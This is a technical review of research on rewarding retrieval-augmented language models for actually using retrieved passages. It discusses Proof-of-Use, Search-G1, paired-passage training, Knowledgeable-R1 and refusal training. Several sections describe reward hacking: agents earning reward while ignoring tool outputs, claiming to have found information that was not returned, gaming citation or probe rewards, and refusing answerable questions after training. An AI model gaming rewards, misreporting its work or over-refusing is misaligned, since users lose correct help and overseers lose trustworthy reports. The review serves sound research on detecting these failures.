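Checks on the finished text can't establish that a reader depends on its passages, so some developers intervene on the passages during training. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) aims to prevent what it calls "tool-call hacking", in which an agent earns a high reward by calling its search tools in the right format and answering correctly, while its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return.

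Ma and colleagues looked for hacking in a 7B agent trained in the style of DeepResearcher and rewarded only for format and correctness. After they gave the agent an extra information source, 94.6 per cent of its calls went to web search and 3.2 per cent to the tool for reading web pages. It was also less accurate on five of seven question sets than an agent without the extra source. They treat the narrow choice of tools as a symptom of hacking, but an agent can overuse one tool and still read everything it returns.

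In a more direct test, Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a tool's response with the single word "content". The agent trained without their method wrote that it had found the information and moved on. The agent trained with their method noted that nothing relevant had come back and tried another tool. Ma and colleagues describe this contrast as typical, but give only one example and no rates.

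Their method requires the agent to begin its reasoning after each search with a verdict, "yes" or "no", on whether the results were helpful. If it writes "yes", it must cite the useful passages by number. The reward for reacting to evidence then depends on how the probability of "yes" changes when the passages do:

$$R_{\text{react}} = \begin{cases} q - q' & \text{if the agent wrote "yes"} \\ q' - q & \text{if the agent wrote "no"} \end{cases}$$

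Here q is the probability of "yes" with the real results, and q′ is its probability with altered results. After a "yes", Ma and colleagues replace the cited passages with unrelated text. If the probability falls from q = 0.9 to q′ = 0.2, the agent earns 0.7. After a "no", they replace one passage with generated text that looks relevant, and the agent earns a reward if "yes" becomes more likely.

This reward applies to the verdict, not the final answer. Reader B could earn the full reward by correctly recognising which passages are on topic, and still answer from memory whenever it knows the answer. The "no" case even rewards the agent for accepting text that may be false.

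The total reward averages this term with two others. One is a citation reward of +1 or −1 for each step, which checks only the form: the tags must be closed, the cited numbers must exist, and a "no" must come without citations. An agent can therefore earn +1 at every step by calling all its results unhelpful, though it would then lose reward elsewhere. The remaining term is for the answer:

$$R_{\text{answer}} = \alpha\,R_{\text{support}} + (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{correct}}$$

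A language model judges both support and correctness. The weight on support, α, shrinks as the agent's accuracy rises, so the emphasis of training shifts from support towards correctness. Ma and colleagues do this because correct answers are rare at the start and so give the agent little to learn from. But this also weakens the pressure for supported answers as the agent becomes more accurate, when it may have more correct answers to recall from memory.

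The resulting agent was more accurate than the one trained with the same tools but rewarded for format and correctness, with F1 gains ranging from 0.6 points on Bamboogle to 7.6 on Natural Questions. But the reward wasn't the only difference, because the new agent had first been fine-tuned on worked examples by GPT-5. Fine-tuning alone gave much lower scores, though it could still have provided a better starting point for reinforcement learning. Ma and colleagues also didn't measure how often final answers changed when the evidence did, so the accuracy gains don't show that the agent became more dependent on the passages.

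### Predicting what deletion would do

Cheng and colleagues' method, Search-G1, ties the reward to the final answer. They apply their deletion test, which leaves the agent's reasoning in place, to a sample of its searches, and they also have the agent answer the same questions without searching. Running both tests on every response in training would be slow, so they train two probes on the agent's hidden states to predict the outcomes. One probe outputs d, the estimated probability that deletion would change the answer, and the other outputs b, the estimated probability that the agent could answer correctly without searching.

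A correct answer then earns

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + \lambda\,d\,(1-b) - \eta\,c & \text{after searching} \\ 1 + \alpha\,b & \text{without searching} \end{cases}$$

where c is 1 if the agent searched more than once and 0 otherwise, and λ, η and α are fixed weights. Wrong and malformed answers always earn less than correct ones. The factor (1−b) is the necessity gate. It gives little credit for depending on evidence when the agent already knew the answer.

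With invented weights of λ = α = 0.5 and η = 0.1, correct responses would earn the following.

| Response | Familiar question (b = 0.9) | Unfamiliar question (b = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1.45 | 1.05 |
| One search, answer read (d = 0.9) | 1.05 | 1.41 |
| Two searches, answer read (d = 0.9) | 0.95 | 1.31 |
| One search, answer recalled (d = 0.1) | 1.01 | 1.05 |

The agent does best when it answers familiar questions directly and, for the others, searches once and reads the results. MedAgent-R1's reward does not distinguish between these two kinds of question. Unlike an outcome-only reward, this one can also distinguish between correct responses.

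Cheng and colleagues prove that GRPO weakens the necessity gate in one situation. Suppose all eight responses are correct after one search, four with d = 0.9 and four with d = 0.1. The two groups' rewards differ by 0.36 on the unfamiliar question and 0.04 on the familiar one, but dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages for both questions. The gate therefore affects the direction of learning only if the responses differ in some other way, such as some not searching. The division also magnifies the probe's errors. If all eight answers depended equally on the evidence but the probe gave them slightly different scores, those differences alone would determine which responses the update reinforces.

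When the deletion test is used in training, an agent that copies a fact from a passage into its reasoning gets a lower reward than one that leaves the fact out until the end, because it can still give the answer after the passage is deleted. VERITAS, by contrast, rewards copying retrieved facts into the reasoning. The problem may matter little in practice, since the labels agreed with the originals in 93 to 96 per cent of cases when Cheng and colleagues also deleted the reasoning or matched how the two answers were generated. The trained agents did write 43 to 44 per cent fewer tokens than the Search-R1 agents on Natural Questions, but they also searched about 36 to 40 per cent less, which probably explains most of the difference.

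An answer can also change because the gap in the text disrupts the agent. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may include such effects. A reward based on this measure could favour agents that fail when text is missing, as well as agents that had been reading the text.

Two related rewards perform the intervention during training instead of predicting its result. According to Cheng and colleagues, CTRL-RAG compares a response's likelihood with and without its supporting documents, while CIPO hides the retrieved text from the model's attention and scores the actions that follow. Comparing likelihoods has the same weakness as RePCS. When memory and the passage agree, the likelihoods may hardly differ, even if the agent took its answer from the passage.

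### Why the probes need refitting

A probe trained only before reinforcement learning soon stops working. When Cheng and colleagues tested this on 2WikiMultihopQA after 150 updates, the AUC of the original reliance probe had fallen to 0.59 for the 3B agent and 0.61 for the 7B agent, where 0.5 is chance. The original probe for closed-book knowledge had fallen to 0.48 and 0.50. Probes refitted during training reached 0.88 and 0.89 for reliance, and 0.79 and 0.80 for closed-book knowledge.

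Reinforcement learning can improve recall, so the agent may come to know more answers as it trains, which changes the correct value of b. The agent also searches and reasons differently, so the probe receives text unlike the text it was trained on. The agent's hidden states may also come to represent the same information differently. Finally, these figures can't rule out that an agent trained to raise the probe's score may find ways to raise it that are unrelated to using evidence.

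Search-G1 therefore repeats the interventions every 25 updates, on a separate set of 300 questions, and refits both probes. Without this, the 3B agent's accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA fell only from 36.8 to 35.7 per cent, while its searches rose from 2.8 to 3.2 per question. Stale probes did more harm to the behaviour they were meant to measure, lowering the agent's graded score for following edited passages from 0.972 to 0.906.

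### A comparison under the same conditions

Accuracy figures from different papers are weak evidence of which reward is better, because the agents use different tools, training questions and starting models. Cheng and colleagues trained several agents with the same base models, search engine and limit of four searches, so their comparison is more useful. In one of the methods they compared, GPT-5 graded how well the evidence supported each response. Another, KbPO, based its reward on the agent's certainty without searching and on the quality of what it retrieved. The table gives results on Natural Questions, with the 3B figure before the 7B figure.

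| Reward | Accuracy (%) | Old answer kept after an edit (%) | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome, with a bonus for direct answers | 35.2, 41.7 | 4.9, 4.6 | 3.3, 3.1 |
| GPT-5 grades the support | 40.2, 47.0 | 3.8, 3.3 | 3.2, 3.0 |
| KbPO | 43.1, 49.0 | 4.3, 3.6 | 2.2, 2.1 |
| Search-G1 | 45.3, 51.2 | 3.4, 2.8 | 2.1, 1.9 |

Search-G1 ranks first on every measure. Its advantage over the outcome reward was statistically significant in a test across four training runs, but its lead in accuracy over the best competing method could be due to chance. Cheng and colleagues also chose its settings partly by its scores on these measures, using separate validation questions.

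The differences in the third column are small in absolute terms. Even the outcome-trained agents kept fewer than 5 per cent of their old answers, so Search-G1 could improve on them by only a point or two. Its clearest practical gain is answering more questions correctly with fewer searches.

Human annotators also found little difference between the methods. In the audit of 3B agents described earlier, they found support for 83 per cent of the outcome-trained agent's correct answers and 84 per cent of Search-G1's. On 600 shared questions, Search-G1 gave correct, supported answers 36.0 per cent of the time, compared with 35.5 per cent for the agent graded by GPT-5. By this standard, rewarding support worked about as well as Search-G1's deletion-based reward, but it required GPT-5 to grade responses throughout training.

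The unexplained discrepancy in Cheng and colleagues' results also affects Search-G1. On the fixed set of 1,024 questions, Search-G1's graded score for searched answers was 0.655, and the outcome-trained agent's was 0.534. Given how the score works, at most about half of Search-G1's answers can have switched to the planted fact, and at most a third of the outcome-trained agent's. The two agents rank in the same order as in the main results, but both appear to follow the edited passages much less often than they did there.

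Removing parts of the reward gives better evidence about what each one does. These are the results for the 3B agent on 2WikiMultihopQA.

| Version of Search-G1 | Accuracy (%) | Graded score | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 36.8 | 0.972 | 2.8 |
| No credit for depending on evidence | 35.4 | 0.797 | 2.0 |
| No charge for repeated searches | 33.8 | 0.920 | 3.6 |
| No necessity gate | 34.7 | 0.877 | 3.1 |
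| No bonus for direct answers | 35.2 | 0.915 | 3.0 |

Without a reward for depending on evidence, the agent followed edited passages less well than both the outcome-trained agent (0.913) and the same model before training (0.877). Its reward still included a bonus for answering directly and a penalty for repeated searches. This result is consistent with search penalties encouraging answers from memory. A developer who adds such a penalty to save money should probably also reward the use of evidence.

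### Pairing each question with two contexts

A developer can also use training data in which the question alone doesn't determine the right response. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) pair each question with two almost identical passages, one sufficient to answer it and one made insufficient by replacing, removing or blurring the key information. The model receives the passage directly instead of searching for it.

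They first used these pairs to test 39 existing models, each instructed to answer only from the passage and otherwise to say that it didn't know. Of these, 35 answered when the passage was insufficient much more often than they declined when it was sufficient. Every model sometimes gave the correct answer when the passage lacked it, and within most model families the larger models did so more often. Models often answered more of the insufficient cases when allowed to reason at length first. Qwen3 32B answered 56 per cent of them with reasoning on and 34 per cent with it off.

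For training, they used GRPO with a reward that depends on the passage:

| Response | Sufficient passage | Insufficient passage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −1 |
| Abstention | −1 | +1 |

A reader that gives the correct answer from memory every time scores +1 on one passage of each pair and −1 on the other, so it averages 0, as does a reader that always abstains. Only a reader whose output depends on the passage can average +1.

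This works because the sufficient and insufficient passages come with the same question. If all the sufficient passages came from one question set and all the insufficient ones from another, a reader could earn +1 every time just by recognising the type of question. Zhang and colleagues tested this with multi-step and single-step questions. The table gives error rates in per cent for Llama 3.1 8B.

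| Training data | Multi-step: answered without evidence | Multi-step: declined with evidence | Single-step: answered without evidence | Single-step: declined with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.6 | 6.5 | 45.4 | 6.0 |
| Multi-step sufficient, single-step insufficient | 63.4 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 61.7 |
| Single-step sufficient, multi-step insufficient | 3.3 | 95.6 | 83.2 | 1.1 |
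| Both passages for every question | 18.1 | 10.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |

With mismatched data, the model mostly learned which kind of question to answer. In the third row, it declined nearly every multi-step question even when the evidence was present. Qwen3 4B was much less prone to this, so the shortcut depends on the model as well as the data. Adding a set of unanswerable questions to ordinary training data therefore risks teaching the model to recognise the set.

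Paired training doesn't remove every shortcut. Zhang and colleagues built the training pairs the same way as the test pairs, often with a language model rewriting the text, so a reader could learn to notice signs of rewriting. It could also check whether the passage contains an answer and then give the answer it remembers, which would earn +1 on both passages of a pair if its memory was right.

A test with counterfactual passages suggests that this second shortcut matters. Zhang and colleagues tested the same questions with passages that agree with the real world and passages that contradict it. The original Llama 3.1 8B gave the passage's answer 84.5 per cent of the time with factual passages and 29.6 per cent with counterfactual ones. After paired training, the figures were 85.8 and 47.0 per cent. The training data included no counterfactual passages, so learning to look for evidence seems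 to have improved the model's reading somewhat. But a gap of 39 points remained, some of which may come from the language model that graded the answers, since such judges can favour their own stored knowledge over what the passage states.

The gains varied widely between models. Llama 3.2 3B rose from 18.2 to 46.4 per cent on the counterfactual passages, while Qwen3 4B rose only from 36.9 to 40.7 and Qwen3 1.7B from 40.2 to 41.7. But wrong answers became less common in all four models. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, they fell from 52 to 34 per cent.

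Training on pairs of passages that give different answers to the same question would remove the remaining shortcut, because a remembered answer could match at most one passage. Longpre and colleagues trained readers on edited passages, which similarly discouraged answering from memory and nearly eliminated it on the questions they tested. Such training also teaches a reader to repeat what the passage states even when it is false.

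## When is a reader right to overrule its passages?

A reader that always follows its passages repeats their errors. In May 2024 a search engine recommended putting glue in pizza sauce and eating a rock every day. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, trace this advice to a joke in a forum thread and a satirical article. The retrieved text supported both answers, and the answers would presumably have changed with the text. The reader therefore passes tests of both support and evidence dependence, even though it would have done better to answer from memory.

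*ClashEval* (2024) tested six models, including GPT-4o, on retrieved text containing wrong answers. The models replaced their own correct answer with the wrong one more than 60 per cent of the time. They did so less often when the retrieved answer was far from the truth, and more often when they had low confidence in their own answer.

The case for strict reading is strongest for private or very recent passages, whose facts the model can't have learned. A reader that overrules those passages is relying on its training, just as it would have needed to do to reject the glue advice. Users who need to check an answer also need a source, which a recalled answer doesn't provide. Rajapakse and de Rijke argue in *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) that in high-stakes fields a model must answer only from the retrieved documents.

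Disagreement between the passage and memory doesn't show which is wrong. Pham Van and Tran tested this with AdaCAD, a method that amplifies the passage's influence in proportion to how much the passage changes the model's output probabilities. They gave Llama 3.1 8B facts from a knowledge graph, some altered to be false. With false facts, AdaCAD's measure of disagreement averaged 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when it was wrong. On questions the model could answer unaided, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer for 70 per cent of the false contexts, compared with 20 per cent for the model reading the same contexts without AdaCAD. Without AdaCAD, the model mostly declined to answer.

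The reader therefore needs some other evidence, and an idea of how reliable its passages usually are. Bayes' rule combines the two:

$$\frac{P(\text{passage right}\mid E)}{P(\text{memory right}\mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{passage right})}{P(\text{memory right})}\times\frac{P(E\mid \text{passage right})}{P(E\mid \text{memory right})}$$

All these probabilities are for questions on which memory and the passage disagree, and E is whatever else the reader can observe, such as its confidence. Suppose a staff handbook is right 19 times as often as memory on such questions, and the reader's level of confidence is four times as common when memory is right as when the passage is right. The odds are still 19 to 4 in favour of the handbook, so the reader should follow it. If a forum is right only as often as memory, the same confidence makes the odds 4 to 1 in favour of memory, so the reader should overrule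 the forum.

### Four cells instead of one rate

The share of conflicts in which a reader follows the passage doesn't measure whether it follows the right passages. The table gives an invented example with 100 questions and two new readers, C and D.

| Memory | Passage | Questions | Reader C | Reader D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 40 | 40 right | 40 right |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | Follows 2, recalls 18: 18 right | Follows 18, recalls 2: 2 right |
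| Wrong | Right | 20 | Follows 18, recalls 2: 18 right | Follows 2, recalls 18: 2 right |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | Follows 4, declines 16 | Follows 4, recalls 16 |

The first row can't show which source a reader used. In the other three rows, each reader follows the passage 24 times out of 60, or 40 per cent. Yet C gives 76 right answers and 8 wrong ones, while D gives 44 right and 56 wrong. A reader that followed every passage would get 60 right, fewer than C but more than D, so neither a higher nor a lower rate means a better reader.

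Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) define separate rates for these cells in *Divide-Then-Align*, and *ERA* (2026) uses the same division. One rate is accuracy when only memory has the answer, and another is accuracy when only the passages have it. C scores 90 per cent on both, and D scores 10 per cent on both. Abstention needs two rates. Recall is the share of the last row that the reader declines to answer (80 per cent for C, none for D), and precision is the share of all its refusals that fall in that row (100 per cent for C). It also helps to separate passages that state something false from those that lack the answer, because Sun, Xie and colleagues count both as failures of retrieval.

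The size of each cell depends on the questions and the retriever. With three retrieved passages per question, Sun, Xie and colleagues found the following for Llama 3 8B:

| Who has the answer | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 12% | 29% |
| Memory only | 3% | 15% |
| Passages only | 52% | 30% |
| Neither | 32% | 26% |

Resisting bad retrieval could therefore gain this model at most about 3 points on Natural Questions, but 15 on TriviaQA.

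Pham Van and Tran draw a more general conclusion. They score a right answer +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0. If a fraction f of the passages are right, any fixed rule for choosing between the sources scores

$$S(f) = f\,S_{\text{right}} + (1-f)\,S_{\text{wrong}}$$

on average, where the two terms on the right are its scores with right and wrong passages. With Qwen3.5 35B, methods that mostly follow the context scored 64 to 72 points out of 100 on right contexts and −57 to −74 on wrong ones. The model without any context scored about −1. A method in the middle of those ranges would beat it only if about half the contexts or more were right.

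### Training a reader to keep a remembered answer

Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles to teach a reader to resist a convincing false passage. If all eight sampled responses repeat the falsehood, they all get a reward of 0 and GRPO learns nothing from them. Knowledgeable-R1, the method in *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025), adds alternative answers from the model's own memory.

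1. The model answers each question several times without the passage and several times with it.
2. For each answer given without the passage, the training program computes how probable the same text would be if the passage were in the prompt. The model doesn't write a new answer.
3. Every answer earns a reward for matching the reference answer.
4. The program compares the recalled answers with one another, and separately compares the answers given with the passage with one another. It then pools the two kinds and computes advantages across the whole pool. In the pool, a recalled answer with a positive advantage becomes more probable *with the passage present*.
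5. The program multiplies the negative advantages of recalled answers in the pool by a factor β between 0.01 and 1, so that failed recalls count for less.

Suppose the passage is false, all four answers that use it are wrong, and three of the four recalled answers are right. The mean reward in the pool is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48. Each right answer gets an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one gets −0.77, before β reduces the penalty on the wrong recalled answer. The model learns to give its remembered answer despite the passage. If the passage is true, all four answers that use it are right, and only one recalled answer is, then each right answer gets +0.77 and each wrong recalled answer gets −1.29. But with β at 0.01, that penalty shrinks to about −0.013, so the update hardly discourages wrong recalled answers directly.

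In training on one question set, β fell from 0.23 to 0.01 within eight steps. The paper interprets this as the model discovering that its context is unreliable. The formula for β suggests otherwise. Let P be the total of the positive advantages of recalled answers in the pool and N the size of the negative total. Since all the advantages in a pool sum to zero, the formula simplifies to

$$\beta = \frac{2P}{N} - 1$$

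limited to the range from 0.01 to 1. It reaches the minimum when P is no more than about half of N, which happens when recalled answers do clearly *worse* than answers that use the passage. The method then protects recall because it is losing.

### What does resistance cost when the passage is right?

The paper claims no loss of accuracy when passages are correct, but its results mostly show a small loss. The test questions come from ConFiQA, which pairs each question with true or counterfactual passages. Half of the passages in training were false. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, over ConFiQA's three question sets, first for ordinary GRPO with passages and then for Knowledgeable-R1. The last column is the share of false passages at which the two methods would be equally accurate overall.

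| Model | Correct passages | False passages | Break-even share of false passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 73.9 → 68.2 | 18.1 → 26.5 | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.3 → 77.2 | 24.2 → 36.9 | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.1 → 78.0 | 38.8 → 47.0 | 21% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 75.7 → 74.9 | 35.7 → 39.7 | 17% |

For the 7B model, the method is worth using even if only one passage in ten is false. For the 3B model, it is worth using only if a large share of the passages are false. A developer can reduce the method's loss of accuracy on correct passages by giving more weight to answers that use the passage. Doubling that weight let the 7B model beat GRPO on one of the three sets, with both correct passages (78.0 against 77.4 per cent) and false ones (32.7 against 19.7).

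The benefit also depends on how many of the training passages are false. On ConFiQA's multi-step questions, the 7B model trained with Knowledgeable-R1 had an accuracy with false passages of 43.9 per cent when half the training passages were false, 29.3 per cent when a quarter were, and 17.3 per cent when 1 per cent were. GRPO reached 14.3 per cent in the 1 per cent case, and the paper takes the three-point advantage as proof that the model learned a genuine decision boundary. But Knowledgeable-R1 was 1.5 points less accurate than GRPO with correct passages, so it would do worse overall in a deployment where 1 per cent of passages are false.

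The paper also reports the 7B model's accuracy in all four cells on questions whose passages contain several conflicts. It labels these results as coming from a different set, but the figures match this one.

| Memory | Passage | GRPO (%) | Knowledgeable-R1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 93.2 | 95.2 |
| Right | Wrong | 46.5 | 79.6 |
| Wrong | Right | 72.2 | 69.1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10.4 | 22.6 |

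"Memory" here means what the original model could answer without passages, so the 22.6 per cent in the last row may partly reflect better recall after training. All of the loss is in the third row, where the reader should accept a correction from the passages.

In the second row, the trained model keeps its old answer about 80 per cent of the time, so its memorisation ratio there is at least that high. In a test of evidence dependence with edited passages, this would be a serious failure. The two experiments are nearly the same and differ only in whether the researcher thinks the reader should follow the false passage. This difference matters less if the reader can recognise false passages in general, but training and testing both used ConFiQA, so the model may have learned signs peculiar to that dataset's counterfactual texts. Search-G1's bonus for direct answers avoids this dispute because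 it rewards recall only when the agent hasn't searched.

### Recalling before reading

Memory can also help a reader choose between passages. In *Efficient Prior-Guided Reasoning for Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation under Conflicts* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the model is asked to write notes from memory before it sees any documents, and then receives the notes and documents together.

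One question is who sang four songs on the soundtrack of *Walk the Line*, a film about Johnny Cash. One document names Reese Witherspoon and another names Cash. The model's notes don't mention Witherspoon, but they identify Cash as the film's subject, so the model rejects the document that names him. It takes the answer from a passage and uses memory only to judge which passage to trust.

It matters whether the model gives its own answer before or after it sees the passage. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) asks for that answer with the passage already visible, and acknowledges that the answer isn't context-free. However, a model that answers first may also keep a wrong answer, as Claude and GPT-5.5 sometimes did when Jeripity Venkata contradicted them in a second turn.

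Yuan and colleagues found both effects in Qwen 2.5 7B. Their training method, BrPr, is meant to keep the benefit without the harm. It uses GRPO with a reward for overlap with the reference answer, and the notes always come from a frozen copy of the original model. Training randomly omits the notes half the time, so the model also learns to answer without them. The table shows exact-match accuracy on Natural Questions, in per cent. The correct passage is always present, and the nine others are irrelevant or contain a substituted answer.

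| Method | Correct passage alone | Correct passage and nine others |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no notes | 59.5 | 36.7 |
| Untrained, notes first | 53.0 | 41.9 |
| GRPO, no notes | 69.7 | 63.0 |
| BrPr, no notes at test | 69.9 | 66.3 |
| BrPr, notes first | 69.4 | 66.6 |

Without training, the notes lowered the score by 6.5 points when the only passage was correct and raised it by 5.2 in the crowded case. After training with BrPr, the loss almost disappeared, and most of the gain remained even without notes. BrPr's advantage over GRPO is only three or four points and doesn't extend to every task. On HotpotQA, BrPr scored 30.9 per cent without notes and 33.0 with them, while GRPO scored 32.9.

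BrPr also left the model vulnerable to bad passages. When Yuan and colleagues removed the correct passage from the top five results, BrPr with notes answered 20.7 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 16.2 per cent for GRPO. The BrPr model scored 25.7 per cent with no documents, so the misleading text lowered its accuracy by five points.

### Rewarding whichever source was right

*RPO* (Yan, Liu and Ling, 2025) trains a model to choose between retrieved text and its own memory. The model answers each question with and without retrieved text, and *RPO* keeps the questions on which exactly one answer is right. It first fine-tunes the model on these questions, then collects new pairs of answers and trains the model to prefer the right answer in each.

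The second stage builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. RPO adds a term for the retrieved text D:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\kappa\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x,D)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x,D)}-\kappa\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x,D)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x,D)}\pm\frac{\kappa}{|D|}\log\frac{\pi(D\mid x)}{\pi_0(D\mid x)}\right)$$

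Here x is the question, y_w is the right answer and y_l is the wrong one. π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before this stage, and κ is a fixed weight. Dividing by |D|, the length of the retrieved text, keeps long passages from dominating. The sign is plus if the answer based on retrieval was right and minus if the answer from memory was right. Training therefore makes helpful retrieved text more probable given the question, and misleading text less probable.

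With Llama 2 7B, accuracy on PopQA was 48.8 per cent without training, 53.6 with DPO and 55.8 with RPO. On Natural Questions the figures were 22.0, 43.5 and 45.3. When all the retrieved text for PopQA was wrong, the untrained model scored 18.6 per cent, DPO 19.3 and RPO 23.5. Yan and colleagues also report gains on PopQA in all four combinations of right and wrong memory and retrieval, including those where the retrieved text was right.

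The comparison with DPO suggests that the extra term helps, by 1.0 to 5.9 points on four question sets, but it isn't obvious why, because a separate retriever chooses the text and the term doesn't involve the answer. On TriviaQA, however, RPO scored 57.6 per cent with Llama 2, while Self-RAG, an earlier method that generates and compares several responses, scored 68.9. *Parameters vs. Context* (2026) also trains the model to choose its source as it writes, using passages that may be correct, wrong, self-contradictory or irrelevant.

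### Declining to answer

When neither the passages nor the reader's memory contains the answer, the reader does better to abstain. Outcome-only training discourages abstention, and in the *EchoSpec* experiments it nearly eliminated it in one model.

Rajapakse and de Rijke trained Llama 3.2 3B to refuse when its documents lack the evidence. They used PPO on questions that need several documents, including versions with all the relevant documents replaced. On those versions, refusing counts as the correct response. The correctness reward grows from ±3 to ±7 during training, and there are smaller rewards for format and fluency. A relevance reward uses a ranking model to compare the written reasoning with the documents:

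$$R_{\text{rel}} = \text{Rel}(q, \text{reasoning}) - \max_{d}\,\text{Rel}(q, d)$$

It is positive only if the reasoning is more relevant to the question q than any single document d is, which should encourage the model to combine several documents. The table gives averages, in per cent, over four question sets.

| Measure | Untrained | Trained without relevance reward | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
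| Refuses when evidence is missing | 62.7 | 94.6 | 90.3 |
| Right when evidence is present | 43.3 | 48.5 | 54.4 |
| Wrongly refuses when evidence is present | 9.9 | 35.9 | 28.2 |
| Right when distracting documents are added | 40.0 | 44.1 | 53.5 |
| Wrongly refuses when distracting documents are added | 17.0 | 46.9 | 36.3 |

Training made the model much better at refusing when it should, but it also nearly tripled wrong refusals when the evidence was present. Accuracy still rose, perhaps partly because training also rewards putting answers in the required tags, and only tagged answers count. The version without the relevance reward would rank first if judged only by refusals on unanswerable questions, but it is worse on every other trained measure in the table.

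The averages depend heavily on StrategyQA, whose questions often need facts that the documents don't state. With distracting documents, the paper reports that the fully trained model wrongly refused 85.6 per cent of these questions and answered 34.5 per cent correctly. Those shares total more than 100 per cent, so they can't describe the same responses. On the other three datasets, the average rate of wrong refusals with distracting documents rose only from about 17 to 20 per cent.

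Refusing whenever the documents lack the answer also loses correct answers that the model remembers. Sun, Xie and colleagues instead train a model to say "I don't know" only when neither the passages nor its memory has the answer. They want Llama 2 13B to answer the 1,978 TriviaQA questions that it could answer from memory when the passages lacked the answer. When neither source has the answer, they train it to prefer a refusal even to the correct answer, since favoring a correct guess would encourage more guessing. Their policy suits general-knowledge questions, while Rajapakse and de Rijke's suits questions about a patient's notes or a contract. Stating the policy in the prompt may not be enough, because the models in *Task Matters* did poorly at keeping to one source when told to.

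Pham Van and Tran's own system can adjust its policy to the collection, using the developer's estimate of the share of contexts that are right. It writes down what the model knows as notes with estimated reliabilities, states both the passage's answer and the remembered one, and then chooses one or abstains. When that estimate matched the true share, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen on their right-minus-wrong scale, against 29.4 for the best existing method. It gained nothing where the model lacked the relevant knowledge. A developer would have to estimate the share by checking a sample of retrieved passages, and repeat the check when the collection changes.
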